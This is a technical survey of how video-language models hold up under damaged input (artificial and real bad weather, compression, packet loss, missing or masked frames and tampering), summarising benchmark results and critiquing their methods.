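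Here too, some questions may be unanswerable from the corrupted video. Automatic checks approved nearly all of the questions using frames from the source videos, and people reviewed only 23 of the 10,841 question groups. Even the model least affected by glass occlusion lost 15.3 points. Such large losses in every model could mean that the glass hid the answer in a fair number of clips, or that all current models share a weakness.

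Across all twelve kinds of damage, the models lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points. The Qwen3.5 family, with five sizes, gives the best view of what size does:

| Qwen3.5 size | Clean | Damaged | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 66.4% | 56.0% | 10.4 | 16% |
| 2B | 75.1% | 63.8% | 11.3 | 15% |
| 4B | 80.9% | 70.7% | 10.2 | 13% |
| 9B | 84.0% | 74.6% | 9.4 | 11% |
| 27B | 88.2% | 80.3% | 7.9 | 9% |

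He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't consistently reduce the accuracy lost to corruption. In percentage points, the loss hardly changes until the larger sizes, but larger models also have higher clean scores, and the loss as a share of those scores falls with each increase in size. The 27-billion-parameter model still loses about one-eleventh of its clean score.

A later release isn't necessarily more robust either. Qwen3.8-27B lost 9.1 points, compared with 7.8 for Qwen3.6-27B, and was also less accurate on clean video. Reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, one of the few models in the test that reasoned before answering, lost 11.2 points, the third-largest loss. This doesn't contradict the comparison between Video-R1 and Qwen2.5-VL, because GLM-4.1V-Thinking comes from a different family.

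### Real bad weather

Rain added by software is convenient because the same clip exists with and without it, but it is unclear how well the results apply to real rain. He, Zhang and colleagues also collected 572 driving videos, nearly all filmed in real rain, snow, fog or darkness. Annotators wrote or revised the questions while watching this footage and left out unsuitable clips, so a person should be able to answer the remaining questions.

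Among the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 87.8% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 86.4% and the open model Kimi K3 85.4%. Smaller or older models scored far lower, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 62.8%. Strong current models can evidently still answer most questions in real bad weather, but how much accuracy they lose is unknown because there are no clear-day versions of the same drives. Scores were highest in fog, at 94.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but each of the four conditions has its own questions, and those for fog may be easier.

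Results in artificial weather also failed to predict which model does better in real weather. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in each of the four artificial driving conditions but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the real ones. The two sets also use different roads, cameras and questions, so the realism of the effects may not explain the reversal. Cosmos-Reason2 may just be better suited to the second set. Either way, a developer choosing a model for driving in the rain should test it on real rain.

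### Why might navigation questions lose more?

Both benchmarks tested Qwen3-VL, but in different sizes. The 13-billion-parameter version lost 13 points on PVRBench, or 25% of its clean score, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 9.6 points on GRAPE-Bench, or 12%. The percentages differ partly because clean scores are lower on PVRBench, which makes each lost point a larger share, but the larger model also lost more points.

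The type of question could explain the rest. Many questions about everyday video concern an object or activity that fills the picture for most of the clip. A kitchen where someone is cooking, for example, is still recognisable when blurred. A question about a drone's route depends on a series of particular moments, such as the turn at a tower, the climb and the street that came into view afterwards. The drone clips last 87 seconds on average, so a model that receives 32 frames gets one about every 2.7 seconds. A landmark may appear in only two or three of those frames, and damage to them can be enough to remove the information needed to answer.

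Navigation also relies on the details that these disturbances remove first. Fog hides distant buildings before near ones, and the distant ones are often the landmarks. Blur weakens the edges that a model could use to judge distance and direction. General knowledge also helps less, because a model can't infer whether a particular drone turned left from what it knows about cities.

Camera motion raises a separate problem for questions about what a drone did, because a model has to infer the drone's movement from how the picture moves. Artificial rotation or zoom adds movement that never happened, and a model that takes it for a real turn has read the altered video correctly. The disturbance may therefore change the correct answer to such questions, in which case some of the measured loss would be an error in the test.

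GRAPE-Bench gives this explanation only limited support. Its driving questions also involve a moving camera, and accuracy on them fell by 6.4 to 9.5 points, no more than on the everyday questions. However, the driving and everyday footage was damaged in different ways, and many of the driving questions are about other road users, not the car's own route. Settling the matter would require putting the same masks on navigation and everyday clips, confirming that people can still answer questions about both, and running the same models on each.

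## What do compression and lost data do to a model's answers?

Ordinary compression reduces a video model's accuracy very little on standard benchmarks, even at strong settings. Losing part of the compressed data can reduce accuracy far more, as can a low bitrate when the question is about small print. These differences come from how a video file stores its frames.

### How a codec shrinks a clip

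Raw video at 1280 by 720 pixels, 30 frames per second and 12 bits per pixel takes 332 megabits per second (Mbps). A live service may have 4 Mbps or less available, so the codec, the software that compresses the video and later rebuilds it, must shrink the data at least 80-fold.

Much of the saving comes from repetition between frames. H.264, a very common codec, stores a few full pictures called keyframes. For the frames in between, it stores only differences, mostly as instructions to copy a block of pixels from another frame, perhaps shifted a little to follow movement, plus a small correction. If a car drives past a wall, the file stores the wall roughly once per keyframe instead of once per frame.

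The codec also throws away detail. It turns each small block of pixels into a set of numbers, some for broad changes in brightness and others for fine texture, then divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. With a step size of 20, a broad value of 87 is decoded as 80, while a fine value of 7 becomes 0. In H.264, the quantization parameter (QP) runs from 0 to 51 and sets the step size, which doubles with every 6-point increase. A lower bitrate requires larger steps. The letters on a medicine bottle depend on the fine values, so larger steps erase them first and leave the outline of the hand holding the bottle.

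### How one lost packet damages many frames

Leaving movement aside, the decoder rebuilds frame $t$ by starting from the keyframe $f_0$ and adding up the stored differences $d_i$:

$$f_t = f_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i.$$

If an error $e$ gets into the keyframe, every frame $f_t$ up to the next keyframe becomes $f_t + e$. When objects move, the copying instructions move the error with them, which produces the familiar smear. Chang and Fu (2022), in *Lost in Transmission*, looked through 400 random clips from the Kinetics-400 action dataset and found apparent examples. Blocky patches on a baby's head and in a wrestler's shadow moved with the motion.

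This makes it less likely that other frames will supply what one frame has lost. The wall still appears in 300 frames, but most of them copy it from a few stored frames, so they can't restore what those frames have lost. Suppose a ten-second clip has a keyframe every two seconds and a model samples eight of its 300 frames. If a single frame of the raw footage is spoiled, there is about a 3% chance that the model receives it. If a keyframe is spoiled, the damage can reach 60 frames, and the model will receive one or two of them. Although packets may be lost independently, the resulting damage carries over from frame to frame until the next keyframe.

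Keyframes are also the most likely frames to lose data, because they are the largest. Networks carry video in packets of about 1,400 bytes. If each packet is lost with probability $p$, a frame made of $k$ packets arrives whole with probability $(1-p)^k$. At 1% loss, a difference frame of two packets arrives whole 98% of the time, but a keyframe of 20 packets arrives whole only 82% of the time.

### Bad networks in 2022

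To measure the effect on models, Chang and Fu streamed videos in real time from a computer to itself through an emulated network. They took the network's settings from measurements of real connections and used a protocol that doesn't resend lost packets. High packet loss caused smears, colour bands and blocks, while low bandwidth mostly cut off the end of the clip.

The table shows accuracy for TSN, an action-recognition network, on Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2, and caption scores for another model, UniVL, on MSR-VTT.

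| Connection | Packet loss | Bandwidth | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 | MSR-VTT captions (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal to India, Wi-Fi | 4.77% | 0.57 Mbps | 23.4% | 9.7% | 37.6 |
| Mexico to California, cellular | 0% | 2.64 Mbps | 66.6% | 21.0% | 41.4 |
| Brazil to Colombia, cellular | 0% | 3.04 Mbps | 68.6% | 18.1% | 41.8 |
| Within India, wired | 0% | 100.42 Mbps | 69.4% | 33.4% | 41.4 |
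| Original video | – | – | 69.4% | 34.4% | 41.5 |

The two cellular links hardly affected scores on Kinetics but cut scores on Something-Something by about 40 to 50%. One reason is that Something-Something clips lost more of their length. The Mexican link cut the median Kinetics clip from 10 seconds to 8.4 and the median Something-Something clip from 4.2 seconds to 1.6. But Something-Something scores also drop more when clips from both datasets are cut to the same length. Given only the first fifth of a second, TSN scored 55.0% on a sample of Kinetics, compared with 67.2% for full clips. On Something-Something it fell from 35.5% to 11.8%. Something-Something actions consist of a change over time, which such a short clip rarely shows.

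On the worst link, Kinetics accuracy fell by two thirds, while the MSR-VTT caption score fell by less than a tenth. Clip length explains part of this difference, since Kinetics clips lost about 40% of their length and MSR-VTT clips about 20%. But it can't be the main reason, because the gap remains when packet loss is the only fault. Raising the loss rate from 0.01% to 10% reduced accuracy on the Kinetics sample from 67.4% to 24.5%, but reduced the caption score only from 41.8 to 35.5.

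Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. A Kinetics answer has to identify the correct action out of 400. BLEU-4 measures how many of a caption's four-word sequences also occur in a human caption. Chang and Fu compared each caption with 20 human ones and kept the best match. A vague caption can score well this way. On the worst link, "a minecraft character is walking around" became "someone is playing a game", which is still true but much less specific.

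The captions changed more than their scores did. When video was streamed over the worst link, 74.4% of captions differed from the originals, but 48.6% differed even without corruption, so only the difference of about 26 points is good evidence of damage. Cutting clips to their first fifth of a second did lower UniVL's caption score sharply, to 19.7, a larger relative loss than TSN's on Kinetics. A clip that short may end before the event that people described, whereas a smeared clip still shows roughly what is happening.

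The accuracy figures in the table probably understate the harm, because Chang and Fu scored only videos that remained readable after streaming. The worst link left 11% of the Kinetics clips and 66% of the Something-Something clips unreadable. For a third network, 3D-ResNet, the main results give an accuracy of 20.3% on the worst link, but an appendix gives 58.1% for what seems to be the same test. The steep fall in accuracy under packet loss alone makes the lower figure more believable.

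On a weak connection, deliberately sending lower-resolution video can improve accuracy. On HMDB51, a set of short action clips, Chang and Fu reduced the videos from 240 to 144 lines and trained a model at that size. Accuracy on the worst link rose from 43.3% to 55.2%, but accuracy on clean video fell by 3.3 points. Switching to H.265, a newer codec that compresses more tightly, did not help. On the Brazilian link, it cut the median clip length from 1.38 seconds to 0.07, and accuracy fell from 43.7% to 28.1%. They used default settings, so this is weak evidence against H.265 in general.

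These models are old, and there is less evidence on how packet loss affects newer ones. *Towards Blind Bitstream-corrupted Video Recovery via a Visual Foundation Model-driven Framework* (2025) gives examples in which GPT-4o failed to describe damaged footage accurately, but examples can't show how often this happens.

### Compression when nothing goes missing

When all the data arrives, strong compression has little effect on accuracy in standard tests. *Performance Evaluation of Action Recognition Models on Low Quality Videos* (2022) re-encoded Kinetics-400 with H.264 at a constant rate factor (CRF) of 30, a quality setting where higher numbers mean stronger compression. Accuracy fell by at most about 1%, whereas packet loss lowered it far more on the same dataset.

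*Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar result for a Video-LLM. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 61.1% on 600 Video-MME questions with the original videos and 60.2% at CRF 38, the strongest compression tested. With a black screen in place of the video, it would score roughly 37%. The original video therefore added about 24 points, of which the strongest compression removed about one.

Lee nevertheless calls this robustness an illusion, for two reasons. First, the steady total hides answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, although 87 to 90% of answers stayed the same at every compression level. Second, compression mattered more for questions that needed the video. Of the 18 questions whose result changed between the original and CRF 38, 11 were ones that a model got right with the video but wrong with a black screen.

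That second argument is weaker than it sounds. By Lee's own counts, compression affected a larger share of the questions that needed the video, but 87 of those 98 (89%) were unaffected, compared with 98% of the other questions. The sample is also very small, and the counts don't produce the ratio of 3.76 that Lee reports.

*HIMMEL* (2026), which proposes a way to feed a codec's motion data to a model, includes a test of an ordinary 32-frame model on Video-MME. As compression increased, accuracy stayed nearly flat up to a QP of about 34 and then dropped.

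One reason for the flat stretch is that models shrink the picture, which would remove some of the detail that a codec discards anyway. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, accepts at most 602,112 pixels, so it loses about 70% of the pixels in a 1920 by 1080 frame.

The effect of compression also depends on the type of question. *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studied still images and found that reading large text and recognising the overall scene held up well, while counting suffered badly. In one example, a model shown a compressed picture of strawberries named the fruit and read the word on the picture but miscounted the berries. Inside the vision encoder, the early features for edges and local texture and the final summary of the scene changed only slowly under compression. The features in between, where the encoder combines local detail into objects, changed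 sharply, and counting presumably relies on them. However, the study mainly used codecs built from neural networks, which leave different artefacts from H.264, so the ranking of tasks may not be exactly the same for H.264.

### Live video assistants

Bitrate matters most for assistants that answer questions about what a phone or a pair of smart glasses is filming. The model runs on a server, so the device has to upload video continuously, often over a weak mobile connection. *Chat with AI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Artic for these assistants, and the same group extended it in *Artic* (2026).

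They start from the idea that accuracy stops improving above a certain bitrate. In one example, a user restocking a shelf asks an assistant to check the products. The assistant answers correctly at 968 kilobits per second (Kbps), so a higher bitrate would not improve the answer. That figure comes from a single conversation, and the bitrate needed must depend on what the user asks. In *Chat with AI*, a model could still report the score of a match when the bitrate fell from 4,000 to 200 Kbps, but it could no longer identify the logo on a player's jersey.

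Wu and colleagues measured how common such failures are by re-encoding the videos of StreamingBench, a benchmark for models that process live video, at 200 Kbps. Only 8% of the questions went from a right answer at high bitrate to a wrong one at low bitrate. The net fall in accuracy may have been smaller, because this count leaves out questions that went from wrong to right.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the questions were too easy and built a new benchmark, DeViBench. In the 2026 version, one model compares the original video with a 200 Kbps copy and writes questions that depend on the difference. A second model answers each question from each video separately, and the question stays only if the answer is right for the original and wrong for the copy. A third model must also agree with the accepted answer. About 23% of the generated questions passed these checks, which left 1,968. In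 the 2025 version, 14.6% passed.

The remaining questions are unusual in that about 82% involve reading text, fewer than 1% concern actions, and 92% need only a single frame. Accuracy on them depends heavily on bitrate, as shown in the table, which also includes Lee's result.

| Study | Model | Questions | Lower quality | Higher quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Qwen2-VL-7B | Video-MME | 60.2% at CRF 38 | 61.1% with original video |
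| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeViBench | 33% at 400 Kbps | 73% at 800 Kbps |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | GLM-4.6V-Flash | DeViBench | 39% at 290 Kbps | 90% above 3,171 Kbps |

### How the choice of questions magnifies the loss

DeViBench cannot show how much accuracy an assistant loses on ordinary questions, because it includes only questions that were answered correctly at high bitrate and incorrectly at low bitrate. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly at high bitrate, then gets 80 of those wrong at 200 Kbps and corrects none of its earlier mistakes, its accuracy falls from 60% to 52%. On a benchmark made up of only those 80 questions, the same model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%.

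Filtering the questions with one model has a milder effect on a different model's score, since the second model will fail on somewhat different questions. To limit the effect, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-4.6V-Flash, which had no part in the filtering. But a close relative, GLM-4.6V, did the final check on the answers, which may have raised the tested model's score at high bitrates. The 2026 filter was Qwen2.5-Omni, the model whose score fell from 73% to 33% in the 2025 results. If the 2025 version used the same filter, its results have a more serious problem, because part of that fall would come from how the questions were chosen.

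DeViBench is still useful for comparing ways of sending video, because people could answer 96 of 100 questions in a spot check, and failing to read a label is a real failure. But neither the 8% nor the benchmark scores measure how often users of such assistants ask about labels.

Another test on StreamingBench, which did not filter the questions in this way, found larger losses. Li, Fan and Zhu (*MoS*, 2026) cut the bitrate by 58% and 75%, and VideoLLM-Online's accuracy fell by 12% and 26%. These cuts are much smaller than the 95% cut from 4,000 to 200 Kbps. But they lowered the resolution and frame rate as well as the picture quality, from 1080 lines at 30 frames per second down to 360 lines at 3, so compression may not be the main cause. The test also used only 50 questions, so each one is worth two percentage points.

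### Spending fewer bits, and surviving lost ones

Artic tries to use the flat part of the curve. The model reports how confident it is that it can see enough to answer, and the phone adjusts the bitrate. If $R_t$ is the current bitrate, $\hat B_t$ the estimated bandwidth and $C_t$ the confidence from 0 to 1, then

$$R_{t+1} = \min\!\left(\hat B_t,\; R_t + w_t(\hat B_t - R_t)\right), \qquad w_t = \delta_t|\delta_t|, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{0.8 - C_t}{0.8}.$$

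Suppose a phone sends 1,000 Kbps over a network that could carry 3,000. At a confidence of 0.4, the bitrate rises to 1,500. At 0.9, it falls slightly to about 970, and the spare capacity absorbs sudden drops in bandwidth.

How well this works depends on how reliably the model's confidence drops when the picture lacks details it needs. In tests with recorded mobile networks and one of two standard methods of estimating bandwidth, the rule cut the average delay from 568 to 477 milliseconds but lowered accuracy by about 4%. So the model's confidence was sometimes high enough to keep the bitrate low when a clearer picture would have helped.

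Artic recovers lost accuracy by allocating bits unevenly across the picture. The model returns boxes around the areas that matter for the conversation, and the phone encodes those areas at high quality and blurs the rest. At 290 Kbps this raised accuracy on DeViBench from 39% to 60%, and the bitrate needed for 90% accuracy fell from over 3,171 Kbps to 908 Kbps. Much of the information that ordinary encoding destroys must therefore be in small parts of the picture. However, the model may be unable to answer a later question about the blurred background.

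For lost packets, *Chat with AI* relies on spare frames. An assistant may read only two frames per second, so if the phone sends 16, there are eight candidates for each frame that the model needs. When the intended frame doesn't arrive in time, an earlier one takes its place. With $K$ candidates, and a probability $P_f = (1-p)^k$ that any one arrives whole, the chance of having at least one is

$$P_s = 1 - (1 - P_f)^K.$$

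At 5% packet loss and ten packets per frame, each frame has a 60% chance of arriving whole. With eight candidate frames, the chance that at least one arrives whole is 99.9%.

However, the formula treats the candidates as independent, but a codec makes them depend on one another. If the first of the eight is a keyframe and the rest build on it, none of them is clean unless the keyframe arrives, so the chance of a clean frame is back to 60%. A real system could avoid this by encoding frames so that they don't rely on lost ones, but that takes more bits. The published test of the method measured delay, which fell from 25.3 to 1.2 milliseconds, but not the accuracy of the answers.

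### Compressing the tokens instead of the picture

The same pattern of a long flat stretch followed by a fall also appears when visual tokens are compressed instead of video. A device could run the vision encoder itself and send these tokens to the server. *Compressing AI Traffic* (Heidari, Tavakoli and Kannala, 2026) tested how far they can shrink. The study compressed all the visual features that Qwen3-VL-8B passes to its language model, rebuilt them, and had the model answer 100 Video-MME questions.

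| Reduction in data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 94.1% | 76% |
| 98.1% | 72% |
| 99.1% | 64% |
| 99.5% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 33% |
| All values set to zero | 21% |

The model normally stores each value in 16 bits. When this was cut by 98.1%, to an average of 0.3 bits per value, the model answered only two fewer questions correctly. A 99.5% cut lowered its score by a third.

The rebuilt tokens' values had collapsed onto a few levels, and many of the weaker patterns in the data were gone. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the language model relies more on coarse structure and on how tokens relate to one another than on precise values. Unlike the bitrate results, this result can't be due to the model shrinking the picture first, because the compression comes after the encoder.

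The zero setting shows that the model was using the video, although 21% probably underestimates how often it could guess the right answer without the video. Only 55% of its replies in that setting named a valid option, and 38% of those were right.

The length of the flat stretch probably depends on the questions here too. Heidari and colleagues found a similar curve when the model summarized long videos, but summaries and most Video-MME questions need little fine detail. The collapse might well come earlier with questions about small print, such as those in DeViBench.

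## Do the remaining frames make up for damaged or missing ones?

The remaining frames usually make up for damaged ones when the evidence stays on screen for much of the clip and the damage varies from frame to frame. They help much less when the question is about an event that lasts a second, or when each frame shows only a piece of what the model needs.

### How likely is one clean view?

Suppose the evidence is visible for a fraction $v$ of the clip, the model receives $n$ frames from random moments, and corruption ruins each frame independently with probability $p$. Any one frame gives a clean view of the evidence with probability $v(1-p)$, so the chance of at least one clean view is

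$$P = 1 - (1 - v(1-p))^n.$$

The table gives this chance for a model that receives 16 frames. It compares a guitar visible for half of a one-minute clip with dropped keys visible for one second.

| Corruption | Guitar ($v = 1/2$) | Keys ($v = 1/60$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.9% | 24% |
| Independent, ruins half of all frames | 99% | 13% |
| Coherent, ruins every frame of half the clips | 50% | 12% |

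About eight of the 16 frames show the guitar, so losing half of them still leaves about four. The keys appear in only 0.27 frames on average, so the model usually has no frame that shows them and rarely has more than one. When $nv$ is this small, the chance of seeing the event, $P$, is roughly $nv(1-p)$, so ruining half the frames cuts it by about half.

Under coherent corruption, neither sampling more frames nor selecting the cleanest ones helps. Losing the protection of redundant frames makes a huge difference for the guitar but almost none for the keys, which had little redundancy to begin with.

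The formula is also often too optimistic because it assumes that one clean view is enough. Detecting which way something moved generally takes two views, and counting events takes a view of every one. If a question depends on two separate one-second events, the chance of capturing both is 5% without corruption and 1.5% when half the frames are ruined.

Wang, Chen and colleagues test models by dropping or shuffling frames with a probability of 0.2. If that means losing one frame in five, the chance of seeing the guitar stays above 99.9% and the chance of seeing the keys falls from 24% to 19%. A test this mild should leave most scores nearly unchanged, even for a model that depends heavily on the video.

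The test also has only 200 videos. Suppose that 6% of answers flip between right and wrong by chance, which is close to the rate at which answers changed when Kang and colleagues only reordered the options. With one question per video, the standard error of a model's change in accuracy is then about 1.7 percentage points, so a change of less than about 3.4 points could easily be chance. Even if the disruption had no effect on any of the 23 models, the largest gain among them would typically be about 3 points. The slight rise that put ShareGPT4Video-8B among the best models is therefore weak evidence that it copes well with lost frames.

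### What if the missing frames held the answer?

A stricter test removes exactly the frames needed to answer the question. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 questions about brief events, such as how many times a volleyball player hits the ball. For 300 of these, annotators marked the start and end of every event the answer depends on. The 609 marked events had a median length of 0.54 seconds, and 88% lasted a second or less.

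Liu and colleagues then deleted the frames that fell within those events and left the rest of the clip in place.

| Model | All frames | Event removed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.7% | 15.7% | 15.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.3% | 14.7% | 10.7 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 20.7% | 13.0% | 7.7 |

Without the event, the models lost between 37% and 49% of their original scores, so the frames before and after it were a poor substitute. Those frames may still have helped, though. With no video at all, Qwen3.6-27B scored 8.0% and Gemma-4-31B 3.4% on the full set of 1,000 questions, well below their scores without the event. Annotators had tried to reject any question that could be answered from the surrounding scenes, but a model can still use those scenes to make a better guess.

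The experiment lacks the placebo test that Jin and colleagues used, which deletes the same number of frames from elsewhere in the clip. Some of the loss might therefore come from having fewer frames or a jumpier clip. The questions about whether something happened provide a partial check. Shuffling the frames disturbs the clip far more, but it didn't lower accuracy on these questions for any of the three models. Removing the event cut accuracy by more than half for all three, for example from 25% to 10% for Gemma-4-31B. The removal test had only 40 such questions, but the difference suggests that accuracy fell because the event itself was gone.

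Moment-Video also shows that redundancy depends on the sampling rate. At one frame per second, an event of median length has a 54% chance of containing a sampled frame. People who inspected the frames the models received at that rate found adequate evidence of only 42 to 44% of the events, because a frame can fall within an event without showing it clearly. At eight frames per second, they found adequate evidence of 90 to 97%.

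The higher rate of eight frames per second would also help when corruption affects each frame independently. An event of median length gets about four frames at that rate, so if half of all frames were ruined, the chance of keeping at least one would be about 94%. At one frame per second, the event gets at most one frame, so the same corruption would halve the chance of seeing it. However, most models in the study could take no more than 128 frames, which covers only 16 seconds at the higher rate.

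The models often answered incorrectly even when their frames contained the evidence they needed. At eight frames per second, people judged the frames sufficient for 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, depending on the model, but the four open models tested answered only 21 to 32% of those correctly. People scored 84% on a sample of the benchmark. At one frame per second, Qwen3.6-27B answered 32% of the questions correctly when its frames contained all the evidence and 21% when they contained none. The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can lose little when frames go missing because it was already getting little from them.

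Choosing frames by their relevance to the question didn't solve the problem either. With 64 frames per video, evenly spaced frames captured 582 of the 609 events. A relevance-based method called AKS captured 567, because it concentrated its frames on some events and missed others. It changed accuracy by less than a point in all three models.

### Can several poor views add up to a good one?

Even if no frame gives a clean view, several bad ones may do so together. Suppose each frame shows the true brightness $s$ of a pixel plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is independent between frames, the average of $n$ frames has noise of only

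$$\sigma_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 16 frames the noise falls to a quarter. A faint letter whose strokes differ from the background by half the noise level is illegible in any single frame, but in the average it differs by twice the noise level. If the noise in any two frames has correlation $\rho$, the result becomes

$$\sigma_{\text{mean}} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

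If the noise in different frames has a correlation of 0.5, averaging 16 frames reduces it by only about 27%. A smear on the lens has a correlation of 1, so averaging doesn't reduce it at all.

A video model may not get the full gain from averaging frames, even when the noise is independent. The letter has to be in the same place in each frame, or the model has to line up the frames first. The averaging also has to happen before the faint signal disappears, which is a problem if the encoder turns each frame into features separately. If the letter leaves no trace in any frame's features, combining 16 sets of them later won't bring it back. This obstacle is likely but not certain, because training could teach an encoder to preserve weak hints.

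Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, examined where Qwen2.5-VL-7B combines information from different frames. Its encoder merges consecutive frames in pairs, applying almost identical filters to the two frames (cosine similarity 0.996). This is close to averaging them, which would reduce independent noise by about 29%. They then measured no attention between different pairs in any of the encoder's 32 layers. The model must therefore combine information from more than two frames in its language model, which attends to all the pairs.

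### Putting together a scene from strips

REVEAL, the benchmark from the same paper, includes a test of whether models can combine partial views. Sethuraman and colleagues took clips from NExT-QA and turned each frame into four masked copies. Each copy shows 24 of the frame's 128 vertical strips, about 19% of the picture, on a black background. The visible strips change from copy to copy, so about six consecutive copies together show the full width of the scene.

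The table shows results on 196 questions about time. "Answers kept" is calculated the same way as Resist Rate. In the main test, models could also choose "Cannot determine from the video". The last column shows results without that option.

| | Original clip | Masked clip | Answers kept | Answers kept, no opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 92% | 97% | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 57% | 19% | 35% | 61% |
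| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 8% | 11% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45% | 6% | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54% | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 43% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

People lose almost nothing, while every model loses most of its correct answers in the main test. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose an answer (last column), it kept about half of its correct answers, so much of its drop to 8% came from not choosing one. Some of the correct answers it kept will have been guesses, but probably not all.

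Without the opt-out, the open models got between 2 and 6% of the masked questions right. That is below chance, since standard NExT-QA questions have five options and random picking should give about 20%. Perhaps the black frames led the models to give replies that weren't among the options. If so, the scores reflect both a failure to combine frames and a failure to answer in the required form.

People also have an advantage because the masked clips play at four times the original frame rate, fast enough for the eye to blend the strips, whereas a model receives separate still pictures. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second becomes 1,200 masked frames, and a model limited to 64 gets about one in 19, each showing a fifth of the picture at a different moment. Even people scored only 20% with horizontal strips in a trial with 25 clips, compared with 80 to 100% with vertical ones.

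A simpler test avoids the limit on frames. Sethuraman and colleagues cut still pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in a two-by-two grid. No single quarter was enough to answer the question. For example, some pictures had a word across the middle, so its letters were split between quarters.

| | Quarters in sequence | Quarters in a grid |
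|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 48% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2% | 49% |

This is better evidence that the models struggle to combine frames, because four frames fit easily within any model's limit. It doesn't quite rule out unfamiliar input as the cause, though Sethuraman and colleagues argue that it does because unfamiliar input should hurt both versions. Four quarters in a two-by-two grid form the original picture, which is familiar input, while a video of picture fragments is not. A fairer comparison would also scramble the grid.

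In a last set of tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B saw the left half of a diagram in one pair of frames and the right half in the next. It still counted the objects correctly and described where they were, but it couldn't follow a line from one half to the other, even when the line was 10 pixels thick. Each task used five runs at a setting that always gives the same output, so the results are closer to single examples than to a measured success rate. They do fit what the encoder looks like inside. The language model can add up objects that each appear whole in some frame, but it receives no good description of a shape that no single frame shows in full.

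A model may cope well with lost frames but badly with occlusion that moves around the picture, even when the same share of pixels survives. When frames are lost, some of the remaining ones still show the whole object, but with moving occlusion the model has to piece the object together from parts visible in different frames.

### Noticing an edit is not the same as surviving it

In *MVTamperBench*, Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024) altered one second at the midpoint of each of 3,487 clips. They made five versions of each clip, with that second removed, partly covered by a black rectangle, turned upside down, repeated, or replaced with footage from another video. They then asked 45 models whether each clip showed signs of tampering.

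This measures whether models detect the edit, which is a different skill from answering other questions despite it. A model could miss the cut and still correctly name the sport being played, or detect it without being able to tell what happened in the missing second. The edit leaves 95% of a 20-second clip untouched, so the redundancy calculation predicts that most ordinary questions would still be easy to answer. For questions about the missing second, the event-removal test in Moment-Video is a much better guide.

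Models vary widely in how well they detect tampering. Agarwal and colleagues score them with F1, which combines the share of a model's tampering alarms that are correct with the share of tampered clips it catches. A quarter of the models scored below about 0.07 and another quarter above about 0.85. A model's score had almost no correlation (0.05) with its number of parameters.

A middling F1 score is weak evidence that a model can detect tampering. Each tampered clip comes with its untampered original, so a model that always answers "yes" catches every tampered clip and is right half the time, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A model that nearly always answers "no" scores close to 0. Much of the spread between models could therefore reflect how readily they say "yes".

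Frame sampling also determines whether a model can detect an edit. If a model receives eight frames from a 20-second clip, one from the middle of each 2.5-second segment, the two nearest the midpoint are at 8.75 and 11.25 seconds, so the model misses an edit that runs from 9.5 to 10.5 seconds. If it receives nine frames chosen the same way, one is at exactly 10 seconds. A missing second is even harder to detect, because its only trace is a jump in the action, and the action already jumps between frames 2.5 seconds apart.

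This fits the finding that models in the middle of the ranking did slightly better with the black rectangle and generally struggled with missing and replaced footage. But the best models did about equally well with all five edits, including the missing second. They may have received more frames, and many of the clips are short. It would also be worth checking whether incidental differences between the edited files and the originals, such as an extra round of compression, reveal the edit.

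### When a wrong frame does more harm than a ruined one

The redundancy calculation assumes that a ruined frame is useless but harmless. However, a frame from the wrong place may mislead the model, and results from *VideoSTF* suggest that this can affect the text it writes. *VideoSTF* measures how often a model's description of a video repeats a five-token phrase. Many of the 10 models repeated phrases even with untouched clips, in under 10% of descriptions for some models and over 80% for ShareGPT4Video.

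The study then added, deleted or replaced one or two frames, or changed the order of all of them. With 32 frames, these edits raised the repetition rate from 7% to an average of roughly 21% for LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2, and from 11% to about the same level for Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the repetition was moderate, and only the worst-affected models often kept repeating themselves until they reached their length limit.

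The more informative experiment altered the same two frames in different ways and left the other 30 intact. Replacing the two frames with frames from another video raised LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2's repetition rate from 8% to 17%. Blurring, compressing, partly masking or adding noise to the original two changed the rate by at most 2%. The 30 intact frames were evidently enough to keep the description stable when the other two were hard to see, but not when they showed a different scene.

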